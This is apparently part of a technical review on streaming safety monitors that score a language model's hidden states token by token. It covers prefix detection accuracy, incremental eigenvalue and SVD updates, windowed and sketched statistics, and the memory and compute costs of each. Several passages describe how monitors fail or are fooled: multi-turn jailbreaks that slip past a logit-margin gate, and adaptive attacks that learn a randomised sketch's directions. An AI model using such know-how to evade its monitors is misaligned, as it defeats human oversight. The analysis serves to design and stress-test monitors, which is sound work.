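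A prefix that doesn't determine the verdict may still predict it fairly well. Researchers have tested this by cutting finished responses short and measuring how much accuracy a detector loses.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a language model's answer is factually correct from the hidden states of one middle layer. They trained it on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, together with Qwen2.5-7B's complete answers, and then tested it with only the first part of each answer. AUROC rose steadily as the network read more, but only by 4.9 points between 5% and 100% of the answer tokens. This suggests that truncating the answer lowers detection performance only slightly. The loss may be even smaller for a detector trained on partial answers, which this one was not.

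Furuya and Tanimura ran a similar test on a statistic called StALT. It measures how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens at each layer, gives more weight to layers where the current token's vector is changing most, and averages the result over the generated tokens. They computed it on the first quarter, half and three quarters of each response. These are the AUROCs for predicting correct answers on MATH-500:

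| Model | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

For the first five models, which are reasoning models, StALT works nearly as well on half of the response as on all of it. It was never a strong predictor for the other two. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it even had a slight tendency to rank wrong answers above correct ones during the first half, so a gate at that stage would have stopped a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

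Both experiments cut responses at a percentage of their final length, which isn't available to a gate while the response is being generated. Token 180 could be a quarter of the way through a response or near its end. The cut also gives away information about the final length, because a quarter of a long response contains more tokens than a quarter of a short one, and length itself predicts correctness. A test at fixed token counts would be closer to what a gate does. Both experiments also measure correctness, which may become detectable earlier or later than harmfulness.

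Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the hidden states of the prompt and the written reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful, for seven reasoning models and four kinds of training data. A probe that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720. Keeping the largest value of each feature across tokens raised this to 0.925, and averaging gave 0.913. The last-token probe did worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Single-token scores also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gate that relied on them would almost certainly raise false alarms. The result for averaging is less settled than the others, because in their ICML website abstract, which covers four models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe average pooling as close to random.

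They also trained a second classifier on how the score changed during the reasoning, including its slope, peaks and level in each third. Where the ordinary pooled probe had an AUROC below 0.70, this added 21.7 points on average. Some of that gain may come from correcting scores that ranked examples in the wrong order. On one dataset, the pooled probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 and the path classifier had 0.802, but reversing the probe's ranking would have given 0.693. The path classifier needs the complete reasoning, so it can act before the final response but not at each reasoning token.

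In the hardest cases, the written reasoning looks safe but the response that follows is harmful, much like an answer that refuses and then complies. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of safe cases, the pooled probe and the path classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases.

### Early signals from the prompt

A detector that performs well after a few tokens may get little of its accuracy from those tokens. In the MMLU-Pro test by Bhatnagar and colleagues, the version that used only the question had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.871 for the version that also used the answer, a gain of 4.9 points. Going from the first 5% of the answer to the full answer gave the same gain, so the first 5% seems to have added almost nothing beyond the question. Across all twelve model-dataset pairs, using the full answer added between 1.2 and 6.9 points.

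The prompt matters just as much in a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. At each step they averaged the ten highest logits among tokens from compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and subtracted the same average for refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I can't". The resulting margin is positive when the model leans towards complying. They recorded it for 720 responses, 60 for each combination of four models and three attacks, and tested how well it predicted which attacks a guard model would judge successful at the end.

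| Margin measured over | AUROC, all responses pooled | AUROC, average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| First five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |

Park and colleagues emphasise the pooled result, in which the first five tokens predict the outcome slightly better than the whole response does. But pooling mixes combinations whose success rates range from 5% to 80%, so a score can predict well by reflecting which model or attack was involved. Within a combination, the first five tokens improve prediction by only 1.2 points over the margin measured before the model has written anything, and the whole response improves it by 4.5. These averages are rough because two of the combinations contain only three successful attacks each, but they suggest that much of the early signal comes from the prompt. An operator can get that part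 of the signal from a prompt filter. Guard models trained to forecast harm can also rely on the prompt, as a later section explains.

Park and colleagues also turned the margin into a gate. If the margin has not leaned towards refusal at any of the first five tokens, the gate stops the response and substitutes a refusal. This cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. But it stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, which build up a misleading context over several messages. Since the gate let these 41 responses through, each must have leaned towards refusal at least once in its first five tokens before going on to comply. The gate also stopped 46.0% of harmless requests that the researchers had put into the format of an attack, although it stopped no harmless questions in plain form. The 46.0% fell to 12.6% when the gate also required a warning sign in the margin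 before the first token.

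## Updating an audit exactly as each token arrives

Premise 3 is that recomputing an audit at every token takes too much computation. A gate can avoid recomputing if the statistic has an incremental update, a rule that computes its value for t tokens from a stored summary of the first t − 1 tokens and the new hidden state hₜ. Several common statistics have a short rule of this kind. Others do not, so engineers truncate the summary or restrict it to recent tokens, and the gate computes something different from the audit.

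### Statistics with a short update rule

A running mean needs only the previous mean and the token count. Staykov (2026), in *Incremental SVD for Large-Scale Dynamic Matrices*, a study that tests streaming methods on simulated data and fund prices, uses the standard rule:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (hₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t.

In the earlier three-token example, the first two states have mean (1/2, 1/2). The third state, (1, 1), is higher by 1/2 in each coordinate. Adding a third of that difference to the mean gives (2/3, 2/3), which is exactly the offline result.

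An exponential average replaces 1/t with a constant α between 0 and 1:

eₜ = (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ + αhₜ.

Older text gradually loses influence. With α = 0.04, a state from 25 tokens ago has about 36% of the newest state's weight. For a running maximum, the gate compares each coordinate of hₜ with the stored value and keeps the larger one. Each of these three rules takes about d operations per token and stores d numbers, which is 16 KB per layer for d = 4,096 and 32-bit numbers.

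The second-moment matrix needs more work. The gate adds the outer product of the new state to a running total and divides by the count:

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + hₜhₜᵀ, Mₜ = Cₜ/t.

An audit might also fit a matrix A to the response itself, so that Ahₖ predicts hₖ₊₁ with the smallest total squared error. The least-squares solution uses the inverse of Γ + Σ hₖhₖᵀ, where Γ is a small regularisation matrix that keeps the inverse well behaved. Inverting from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after the addition of one outer product, avoids this. If P is the current inverse, x the latest input state and y the state that followed it, the update is:

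g = Px/(1 + xᵀPx)
P ← P − g xᵀP
A ← A + (y − Ax)gᵀ.

Suppose each state is a single number, the first three states are 1, 2 and 5, and there is no regularisation. After the first pair, A = 2 and P = 1. For the second pair, g = 2/5 and the prediction error is 5 − 4 = 1, so A becomes 2.4. Solving for both pairs at once gives the same answer, (1×2 + 2×5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.4.

In *Streaming Operator Inference for Model Reduction of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems*, Koike, Mohan and colleagues (2026) use this method to build fast approximations of physical simulations. They report that each step takes time and memory on the order of d². They also warn that the update to P subtracts nearly equal matrices, which can magnify rounding errors. A variant that stores a triangular square root of P is more stable and takes time and memory of the same order. For a 500-token response with d = 4,096, regularisation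 is necessary because 499 input states cannot determine a matrix with 4,096 columns. The fitted A then depends heavily on the choice of Γ.

| What the gate stores | Operations per token | Memory per layer, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean, exponential average or maximum | about d | 16 KB |
| Second-moment matrix | about d² | 67 MB |
| Least-squares matrix A and inverse P | a few times d² | 134 MB |
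| Every hidden state so far | d, to copy the new state | 8 MB after 500 tokens |

The linear-dynamics audit by Akrout and colleagues is easier to convert than this table suggests, because it fits its matrices before the response begins. After each token, a gate would apply the safe and unsafe matrices to the previous token's vector and add each matrix's squared error to its own running total. It would need to store only the two totals and the last vector for each response. Premise 3 fails for this audit if the model that supplies the token vectors is causal.

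### When the summary is larger than the data

A second-moment matrix for d = 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, so it takes 67 MB for each layer of each response in progress. The hidden states for 500 tokens take only 8 MB per layer. The matrix takes less memory than the states only after 4,096 tokens, or about 2,050 if the gate stores only half of the matrix, which is symmetric. For 32 layers and 100 simultaneous responses of 500 tokens, the full matrices would take about 215 GB, compared with 26 GB for the states.

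Keeping the states also makes it possible to compute the eigenvalues exactly with less computation, using the response's Gram matrix. This is the t-by-t table of inner products between the hidden states, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Cₜ. In the three-token example, the Gram matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. Dividing them by the number of tokens, 3, gives 1, 1/3 and 0, and the first two are the eigenvalues of M.

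A new token adds one row and one column to the Gram matrix. At token 500 this takes about 2 million multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the outer product. The gate must still recompute the eigenvalues, but of a matrix with 500 rows instead of 4,096. That work grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so it falls by a factor of about 550.

Stored states also help with LatentAudit, where a later word can change which eight tokens the audit selects. A gate that keeps all the states at the audit's layer can rerank the tokens after each new one and average the current top eight without rerunning the language model. The result matches what the audit would compute on that prefix.

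### Statistics that resist updating

A singular value decomposition, or SVD, describes a table by a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much of the table lies along it. For H(t), the squared singular values divided by t are the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix. According to Staykov, a full SVD of an m-by-n table takes on the order of mn times the smaller of m and n operations. For a prefix of t tokens, with t below 4,096, that is on the order of 4,096t². Repeating the decomposition at every token up to 500 takes about 167 times as many operations as doing it once at the end.

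Whether that is too much depends on the response's length. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for 500 tokens. Running 500 fresh decompositions at one layer takes about 0.17 trillion by the formula above, which leaves out constant factors. At 4,000 tokens, the decompositions take about 87 trillion operations and the model takes 64 trillion. For one layer, Premise 3 is therefore weak when the response is short and strong when it is long. Operation counts also understate the delay, because decompositions are harder to parallelize than the model's own arithmetic.

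Updating the eigenvalues of a growing attention graph takes much more computation than updating the graph itself. In Noël's method, a new token leaves the existing edge weights unchanged, provided that the weights for combining the attention heads stay fixed. Token t adds an edge to every earlier token, and updating the Laplacian L to include these edges takes only about t additions. But each edge changes L by a separate outer product, so token 500 brings 499 of them at once, and a shortcut like Sherman–Morrison no longer reduces the computation. The gate has to solve for the eigenvalues again, which takes time that grows with t³.

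Noël's smoothness measure is easier to update than the Fiedler value. Each new token adds terms to both of its sums, and only the largest eigenvalue has to be recalculated. An iterative solver that starts from the previous eigenvector can usually find that eigenvalue quickly, but only to a chosen accuracy.

In persistent homology, the part of the barcode that records the distances at which groups of points merge can be updated exactly as each token arrives. Those distances are the edge lengths of the shortest tree that connects all the points. When a point arrives, the new tree needs only edges from the old tree and edges to the new point, so the gate can ignore every other pair. In the three-token example, the old tree is one edge of length √2. When h₃ arrives, two edges of length 1 replace it.

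Loops are much harder to update because the 500th point can form 124,251 new triangles with pairs of earlier points. These triangles enter the calculation at many distances, including small ones, so they can change when an old loop fills up or whether it forms at all. A method can reuse parts of the earlier calculation, but it has no fixed-size summary that directly gives the new barcode.

### Incremental SVD and its accumulating error

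Incremental SVD updates the existing decomposition when a new row arrives, instead of recomputing it. It splits the row into a part that lies along the stored directions and a remainder. It then decomposes a small matrix built from the stored singular values, the row's coordinates along the stored directions and the length of the remainder. This gives the rotation that turns the stored directions and the remainder's direction into the updated set.

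This update is exact apart from rounding error, but the number of directions grows by one with almost every token. To limit this growth, the method keeps only the k largest singular values and their directions. A gate that needs only the eigenvalues and directions can then store about k vectors, which take 330 KB for k = 20 and d = 4,096.

In the three-token example with k = 1, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal singular values after two tokens, so truncation must drop one. Suppose it keeps (1, 0). Half of the squared length of the third state, (1, 1), then lies outside the stored direction, and the update gives a largest squared singular value of 2.62. The true value is 3, because the discarded second token also contributes to the direction (1, 1). The stored direction ends at about 32 degrees from the first axis instead of 45.

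The same thing can happen repeatedly in a long stream. If a response starts to use a new direction, each token may add too little to displace the weakest stored direction, so the method discards the contribution each time. In the full table, these small contributions would add up. Koike and colleagues also note that errors in the directions depend on the gaps between singular values. Directions with nearly equal singular values are easy to confuse.

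Staykov measured the drift as an error ratio, the error of the incremental approximation divided by that of the best approximation with the same k. This ratio is 1.18 in the three-token example. The main simulation made 10,000 small changes to single entries of a 50-by-40 table. The mean ratio was 1.118 when the method never recomputed the decomposition, and 1.026 when it recomputed it fully every 1,000 changes. However, the simulation changed existing entries, whereas a language model only adds rows.

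A second test resembles a response more closely. It decomposed 250 days of daily returns for 60 exchange-traded funds, then added one row for each of 1,393 further days. With k = 5 and no refresh, the estimated covariance matrix ended about 7.5% away from the best rank-5 estimate, and the stored directions were off by as much as 0.97 radians, or 56 degrees. Refreshing every 20 days kept the median covariance error at 0.12%.

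Much of the drift followed the market crash of early 2020. Without a refresh, the covariance error rose from 1.4% to 5.4% within 40 trading days. The onset of harm in a response may be a similarly abrupt change. If so, a truncated summary would be least accurate just when accuracy matters most for the gate. Nobody can infer the size of that effect from fund returns, because they have 60 columns rather than thousands.

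A gate can calculate how much it has lost. For a table that only gains rows, Staykov proves that the squared error equals the total squared length of all the rows minus the sum of the stored squared singular values, as long as no remainder is small enough for the method to treat it as zero. In the three-token example, the squared error is 4 − 2.62, or 1.38, compared with a minimum of 1. This measures the error in reconstructing the table, and even a small error could move a score across its threshold. Sketches, covered in the next section, limit such errors in advance.

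Refreshing also requires the original rows. Keeping them for a 500-token response takes 8 MB per layer, the same storage that the exact Gram calculation needs. For short responses, then, incremental SVD with refreshes can save time but not memory.

### Restricting the audit to a sliding window

A gate can also compute its statistic over only the last N tokens. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to hallucinations. At each step, it joins the hidden states of several layers into one vector of length D and stacks the latest N vectors into an N × D matrix. An SVD of this matrix gives the eigenvalues of its second-moment matrix.

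The method turns the eigenvalues into 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between successive ones, and the entropy of the spectrum, which is high when many directions have similar weight. Other features measure the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution of eigenvalues expected from a large table of independent random numbers. A GRU, a small recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, processes the features in order and estimates the chance of a hallucination. A longer account, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), describes a gate that can halt generation when this estimate passes a threshold.

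Each window takes on the order of N²D operations. With eight layers of 4,096 numbers, D is 32,768, so a window of 25 tokens takes about 20 million operations and one of 50 takes about 82 million. An exact update would take fewer, because the gate could keep the window's Gram matrix, delete the oldest row and column, and compute only N new inner products. For N = 25, this takes about 0.8 million multiplications, plus the work of computing the eigenvalues of a 25-by-25 matrix.

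A windowed statistic takes little compute because the work per token no longer grows with the response, but it differs from the statistic the audit uses. In the three-token example, the last window of two tokens has eigenvalues of 1.31 and 0.19, whereas the whole response has 1 and 0.33. An operator therefore can't reuse the audit's threshold. A windowed gate may also miss responses that the audit would flag, whereas a gate that runs the unchanged audit on every prefix would flag them too.

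The change may still be an improvement. At token 250 of the pesticide answer, the full prefix is mostly harmless, but a 25-token window contains only harmful text. At token 180, when the harm begins, 24 of the 25 tokens in the window are harmless.

These are EigenTrack's results for hallucination detection with a GRU:

| Model | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 1B | 0.842 | 0.790 |
| LLaMa 3B | 0.861 | 0.808 |
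| LLaMa 7B | 0.894 | 0.851 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.824 | 0.798 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.931 | 0.881 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.888 | 0.839 |
| LLaVa 7B (text and images) | 0.941 | 0.892 |

For LLaMa 7B, the best competing method, which uses the eigenvalues of attention maps, had an AUROC of 0.871. Ettori and colleagues attribute their results to hidden states drifting towards noise. Their plots for a 3-billion-parameter model only partly fit this explanation. Hallucinated responses had higher entropy and were closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law, as expected, but their largest eigenvalues also had a higher sum, which Ettori elsewhere treats as a sign of structure. This sum isn't divided by the total of all eigenvalues, so it may just reflect longer hidden-state vectors.

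### The best window length

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) reports that a window of 25 tokens best balances accuracy and latency. The EigenTrack paper and the longer thesis both give a range of 25 to 50 tokens. The thesis reports detector latency below 10 milliseconds in that range, and an AUROC above 0.88 for most models, from a test on 20% of the hallucination data.

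This optimum is a compromise rather than the point of highest accuracy. AUROC was higher with shorter windows and fell slowly as they grew, although the same accounts describe estimates from windows below 25 tokens as noisy. Latency fell with longer windows because the method had fewer of them to process, which is surprising for a per-token gate. If the window moved forward one token at a time over a 128-token response, doubling its length from 25 to 50 tokens would reduce the number of windows only from 104 to 79, while quadrupling the operations for each.

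The measurements therefore probably come from windows that advance in larger steps, even though the paper describes an update at every token. With separate blocks of 25 tokens, a detector could not react to harm that begins at token 180 until the block ends at token 200. An operator who wants a decision at every token would have to measure the trade-off again.

### What EigenTrack may be detecting

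Ettori and colleagues created the hallucinated cases by pairing a passage with an unrelated question and letting the model answer. For the factual cases, they used the passage's own question. A larger language model then checked the answers. The two groups' prompts therefore differ before the model writes anything, so EigenTrack may be detecting a mismatch between passage and question rather than an error in the answer. The paper's test on unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness, since it compares general questions with questions about European law. On that test with LLaMa 7B, EigenTrack had an AUROC of 0.924, and a simple cosine distance reached 0.920.

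The prompt could have already contained the signal even though AUROC was close to chance after the first few tokens, rose fastest between tokens 8 and 16, and levelled off after about 32. A window with two or three rows has only two or three nonzero eigenvalues, so the features could miss a signal that was already present in the hidden states. A classifier that reads only the prompt, like the one Bhatnagar and colleagues used as a comparison, would help determine whether the signal was there from the start.

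Ettori and colleagues interpret the early rise as a warning that comes before errors appear in the text. Their labels apply to whole responses and don't mark where an error begins, so the experiment cannot show that the rise comes first. The thesis also suggests that long answers need continuous tracking only in the opening, but the responses in the experiments had at most 128 tokens. In the pesticide answer, a monitor following this advice would have stopped tracking continuously well before the harm began at token 180.

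## Approximating an audit with a compressed summary

A gate that stores every hidden state can compute eigenvalues exactly, but its memory use grows with the response. With 4,096 numbers per state, storage takes 8 MB per layer at 500 tokens and 164 MB at 10,000. Truncated incremental SVD uses a fixed amount of memory, but an operator can't know in advance how far its result will drift from the exact one. A sketch is a small summary of a long stream from which a gate can approximate a statistic with a known error bound. Sketches suit audits that depend on the eigenvalues of a long response. Means and running totals don't need a sketch because a gate can compute them exactly with little memory.

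### Random projection

*Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (Woodruff, 2014) describes linear sketching as multiplying a large matrix by a suitable, usually random, matrix so that the slow computation can run on a much smaller one. To sketch a response this way, a gate keeps ℓ rows of d numbers, all initially zero. For each new token, it scales the hidden state by 1/√ℓ and either adds it to or subtracts it from each row, choosing the sign at random for each row. This takes about dℓ operations per token.

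In the three-token example, a sketch with a single row depends heavily on the signs:

| Signs for h₁, h₂, h₃ | Sketch row | Estimated largest eigenvalue of C₃ |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | (2, 2) | 8 |
| +, +, − | (0, 0) | 0 |
| +, −, + | (2, 0) | 4 |
| −, +, + | (0, 2) | 4 |

The true eigenvalue is 3. The four estimated matrices average to exactly C₃, the sum of the states' outer products, but each gives the wrong eigenvalue, and one misses the response entirely.

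More rows reduce the scatter. *Numerical Linear Algebra in the Streaming Model* (Clarkson and Woodruff, 2009) builds on a bound showing that, with ℓ rows, the root-mean-square error of the whole estimated matrix is at most √(2/ℓ) times the total squared length of the states. For 500 states of length 1 and 50 rows, the bound is 100. The error in a single eigenvalue can't exceed that of the whole matrix and is usually smaller.

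A gate also needs the estimate to be accurate at every token rather than once. To keep the chance of any bad estimate in 500 checks below 1%, it is enough to limit the chance at each check to 0.002%. The number of rows in Clarkson and Woodruff's guarantee grows with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so this takes about 2.3 times as many rows as a single check with a 1% chance of failure.

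### Frequent Directions

Frequent Directions, a method that Liberty introduced in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (2012), uses no random numbers. It extends an old technique for finding common items in a stream with only a few counters. When all the counters are in use, the technique subtracts the same amount from each, which frees the smallest and leaves the common items with high counts. Frequent Directions does the same with directions:

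1. **Fill.** Copy each new hidden state into an empty row of a buffer B with ℓ rows.
2. **Decompose.** When the buffer is full, compute its SVD, which gives up to ℓ perpendicular directions and their squared singular values.
3. **Shrink.** Subtract the smallest squared singular value from all of them, so that at least one becomes zero.
4. **Continue.** Rebuild the rows from the reduced values and put the next state in an empty row.

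With ℓ = 2, the first two states of the three-token example fill the buffer. Both squared singular values are 1, so the shrink step empties the buffer. After the third state is added, the sketch has the direction (1, 1) and a squared singular value of 2. The direction is exactly right, but the true value is 3. Truncated incremental SVD gave a closer value, 2.62, but its direction was off by 13 degrees.

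A shrink step that subtracts δ reduces the sketch by at most δ along any one direction, but it removes ℓδ from the sketch's total squared length. The response supplies only a limited amount of squared length, so the shrinks cannot add up to more than that amount divided by ℓ. For every direction x of length 1, this gives

0 ≤ |H(t)x|² − |Bx|² ≤ |H(t)|²/ℓ,

where |H(t)|² is the total squared length of all the states. The sketch never overestimates, and 500 states of length 1 with 50 rows allow an underestimate of at most 10. For the three-token example the limit is 4/2, or 2, and the actual error is 1.

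Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, prove a tighter limit for states that lie mostly along a few directions. The error is at most R/(ℓ − k) for any k below ℓ, where R is the squared length left over after the best k directions. If ten directions hold 80% of the squared length of the 500 states, the limit is 100/40 = 2.5 instead of 10.

Liberty compared Frequent Directions with random projection and two other random techniques on artificial matrices of 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns. In the plotted example, which had a 50-dimensional signal and little noise, Frequent Directions was much more accurate than all three. With small sketches, the random techniques did worse than a sketch of all zeros. The matrices were designed so that a few directions dominate, which suits Frequent Directions, so its advantage may not be as large on hidden states.

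### Which statistics the bound protects

The bound limits the error in every eigenvalue of Cₜ to the same absolute amount, so it is useful for large eigenvalues but nearly useless for small ones. If the limit is 10, a sketched eigenvalue of 200 means the true value is between 200 and 210, while a true eigenvalue of 3 may appear as 0.

The sum of squared projections on a strong direction is equally safe, because it is the quantity in the bound. But an operator who already knows the direction does not need a sketch, since one inner product and one addition per token give the exact sum. The sketch helps when the important direction differs between responses and the gate has to find it.

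Two common summaries of the eigenvalues have no such protection. The log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms, so a single small eigenvalue can change it greatly. Spectral entropy can depend mostly on small eigenvalues if there are many of them. Suppose 500 states of length 1 are all perpendicular. All 500 nonzero eigenvalues are 1, so the sum of their logarithms is 0 and the entropy is ln 500, about 6.2. A 50-row sketch fills up with equal values every 50 tokens and shrinks to zero, so at token 500 it contains only zeros. Its largest eigenvalue is wrong by just 1, but the gate can't compute either summary from it. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue would avoid the logarithm of zero, but the result would depend mainly on the constant.

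An audit that inverts the response's own covariance matrix has the same weakness, because inversion gives the smallest eigenvalues the most weight. LatentAudit avoids this problem because its covariance matrix comes from calibration examples.

Frequent Directions also blends tokens, so a gate can't recover the distance between two particular tokens from the sketch. For audits based on persistent homology, a random projection can instead reduce the dimension of each hidden state separately, which approximately preserves the distances between tokens. The number of stored rows still grows with the length of the response.

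### When the score is close to the threshold

Suppose an audit flags a response when the largest eigenvalue of Cₜ exceeds 60, and the states have length 1. At token 500, a 50-row sketch gives three kinds of result:

| Sketched eigenvalue | Possible true values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 62 to 72 | flag |
| 55 | 55 to 65 | undecided |
| 48 | 48 to 58 | pass |

A new token can only raise the largest eigenvalue of Cₜ or leave it unchanged, so if the gate flags a prefix with certainty, the audit would also flag the finished response. This guarantee doesn't hold for an audit that divides the eigenvalue by the number of tokens.

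The gate can often narrow the range without extra rows. The error is at most the sum of the amounts subtracted so far, which the gate can record. If those amounts add up to 4, a sketched value of 55 means the true value is at most 59, and the response passes. The general limit is also smaller earlier in the response. At token 180 it is 180/50, or 3.6.

Using 100 rows would halve the limit at token 500 to 5. The true value could then be at most 60, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The extra rows would double the memory and roughly double the average work per token. A limit of 1 would take 500 rows, so the gate might as well store the 500 states.

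An operator can also leave scores between 50 and 60 undecided. Letting a response continue while its score is in this range may delay an alarm, whereas stopping it adds false alarms. How often this matters depends on how many real responses score near the threshold.

A third option is to compute the exact eigenvalue whenever the sketch is undecided. This requires the original states. The gate can store them, in which case the sketch saves computation but no memory, or it can run the language model on the prefix again, which takes far more computation than the eigenvalue. The gate doesn't have to repeat the exact computation at every token, because adding a state of length 1 raises the eigenvalue by at most 1. If the exact value is 57, it can't exceed 60 within the next three tokens.

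The exact eigenvalue may not matter, since it is only a proxy for harm or error. An operator could use labelled responses to set a new threshold on the sketched scores. How accurately the scores classify those responses then matters more than how closely they approximate the eigenvalue.

### Average and worst-case time

Decomposing a full buffer takes on the order of dℓ² operations. Ghashami and colleagues reduce the average per token, without changing the error bound, by doubling the buffer to 2ℓ rows and subtracting the ℓth largest squared singular value, which empties at least ℓ + 1 rows at once. With ℓ = 50 and d = 4,096, the first shrink comes at token 100, and later ones come at least 51 tokens apart. Ignoring constant factors, each shrink takes about 41 million operations, or 0.8 million per token averaged over 51 tokens.

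A user watching text appear may notice the longest delay rather than the average one. Most tokens require only a copy of the new state, but an occasional token has to wait for the whole decomposition. If a server starts many responses together, their shrinks may also happen on the same steps.

Ghashami and colleagues describe a way to spread the work evenly across tokens. One sketch receives new states while a second completes a small part of its decomposition at each token. The sketches swap roles every ℓ tokens, and the method can merge them without weakening the bound. This limits the work at every token to the order of dℓ but doubles the memory again. For ℓ = 50, storage rises from 0.8 MB in the basic method to 1.6 MB with the larger buffer and 3.3 MB with two such buffers. At 500 tokens, the two-sketch version uses only about 60% less memory than storing every state.

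These figures cover updating the sketch, but a per-token gate must also compute an eigenvalue from it at every token. It can use the buffer's Gram matrix, which has at most 100 rows, whereas the exact method's has 500 rows by token 500. Adding a new state to the smaller matrix takes at most 0.4 million multiplications, about a fifth of what the exact method needs at token 500.

Some streaming methods give no results until all the data have arrived. SketchySVD, which Koike and colleagues tested for physical simulations, uses random matrices to compress data as they arrive but computes the SVD only at the end. Its memory use is low enough for streaming, but a gate would have to repeat that final step every time it made a decision.

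### How much memory exact answers need

Clarkson and Woodruff prove that some exact matrix statistics have no small summary. An algorithm that reads a matrix once needs on the order of k² bits of memory to decide whether the matrix's rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is at least k, even if it may err with probability up to 1/3. Similar limits apply to checking whether a matrix is invertible and to estimating its determinant or eigenvalues with a small relative error.

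Their lower bounds are proved using a game between two people. Alice encodes a string of bits in part of a matrix, runs the algorithm on it and gives the algorithm's memory to Bob. Bob adds entries of his own and uses the algorithm's answer to work out one of Alice's bits. If he can recover any bit he is asked for, the memory must hold roughly as much information as the whole string.

The result does little to support premise 3 for ordinary responses. For k = 500, k² bits is about 31 KB, up to an unknown constant factor, while storing the 500 states takes 8 MB, so a gate that keeps its states has ample memory to compute the rank exactly. The theorem also concerns memory rather than time, and it covers streams in which any entry can change repeatedly. Hidden states could be an easier case because they arrive one row at a time and never change.

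Woodruff (2014) shows in *Low Rank Approximation Lower Bounds in Row-Update Streams* that when a matrix arrives row by row, finding k directions whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best k requires on the order of dk/ε bits. Frequent Directions stores on the order of dk/ε numbers, so a better algorithm could save little beyond the bits used for each number. Unlike the exact methods, Frequent Directions doesn't need more memory as the response gets longer. At 10,000 tokens, the 100-row buffer still takes 1.6 MB, about 1% of the space needed for the states, and the error limit is still 2% of their total squared length.

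### Inputs that depend on earlier verdicts

The usual guarantee for a randomised sketch assumes that the whole stream is fixed before the algorithm draws its random numbers. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, show that the guarantee can fail when an attacker chooses inputs based on earlier outputs. Their attacker submits random vectors to a sketch that classifies each as short or long. Vectors classified as long tend to have slightly larger components along the directions that the sketch measures. By combining many of these vectors, the attacker learns almost all of those directions and can then choose vectors whose length the sketch often misjudges. The attack takes a polynomial number of queries and works on every linear sketch that is substantially smaller than its input.

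That attack requires both additions to the stream and deletions from it, whereas a response only grows. However, *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) shows that an adaptive attacker can defeat a classic randomised sketch for sums of squares using additions alone. It also points out that deterministic algorithms are immune because their guarantees cover every possible input. Frequent Directions is deterministic, so it has this immunity, but an attacker could still try to keep harmful content out of the strong directions it preserves.

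A gate that only halts reveals little about its random signs during a single response. It outputs "continue" at every token until the first alarm, so the text up to that point can't have adapted to the signs. The ordinary guarantee then holds, provided that the operator accounts for the number of checks. An attacker can learn more by submitting many prompts against the same signs and observing which responses are stopped. Drawing new signs for each response prevents this, and is easy because every response starts with an empty sketch.

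New signs don't help if the system uses the score during the response, for example to steer the model or resample a sentence, because later tokens then depend on earlier estimates. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues address this with sketch switching, which keeps several independent sketches and moves to another when the published estimate has changed enough. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), a paper on counting distinct items, describes a general method that keeps about √t copies to answer t adaptive queries. For 500 queries, that is about 22 copies. With 50 rows each, they would hold 1,100 rows, more than twice the number of hidden states in the response.

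### Published monitors and running costs

None of the safety monitors described so far keeps a sketch of a response across tokens. MechAudit comes closest, but it applies its random projection only to the prompt's last token, before the response begins. Their detection results therefore don't show how much accuracy a per-token gate would lose by using a sketch.

Engineers have, however, put similar calculations into the generation loop to make generation faster. Some recent language models replace most of their attention layers with layers that compress the earlier text into matrices of fixed size, called recurrent states. *SINKSTATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full SVD of all these matrices takes about 4,000 milliseconds for a 4-billion-parameter model serving 128 requests, compared with 20 to 30 milliseconds for a normal generation step. Their system instead collects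 several tokens and decomposes them together with only the strongest part of each matrix. It leaves the remaining clean-up to the server's CPUs, which are mostly idle. Generation became 1.25 times as fast on average, because the compressed matrices require less memory traffic.

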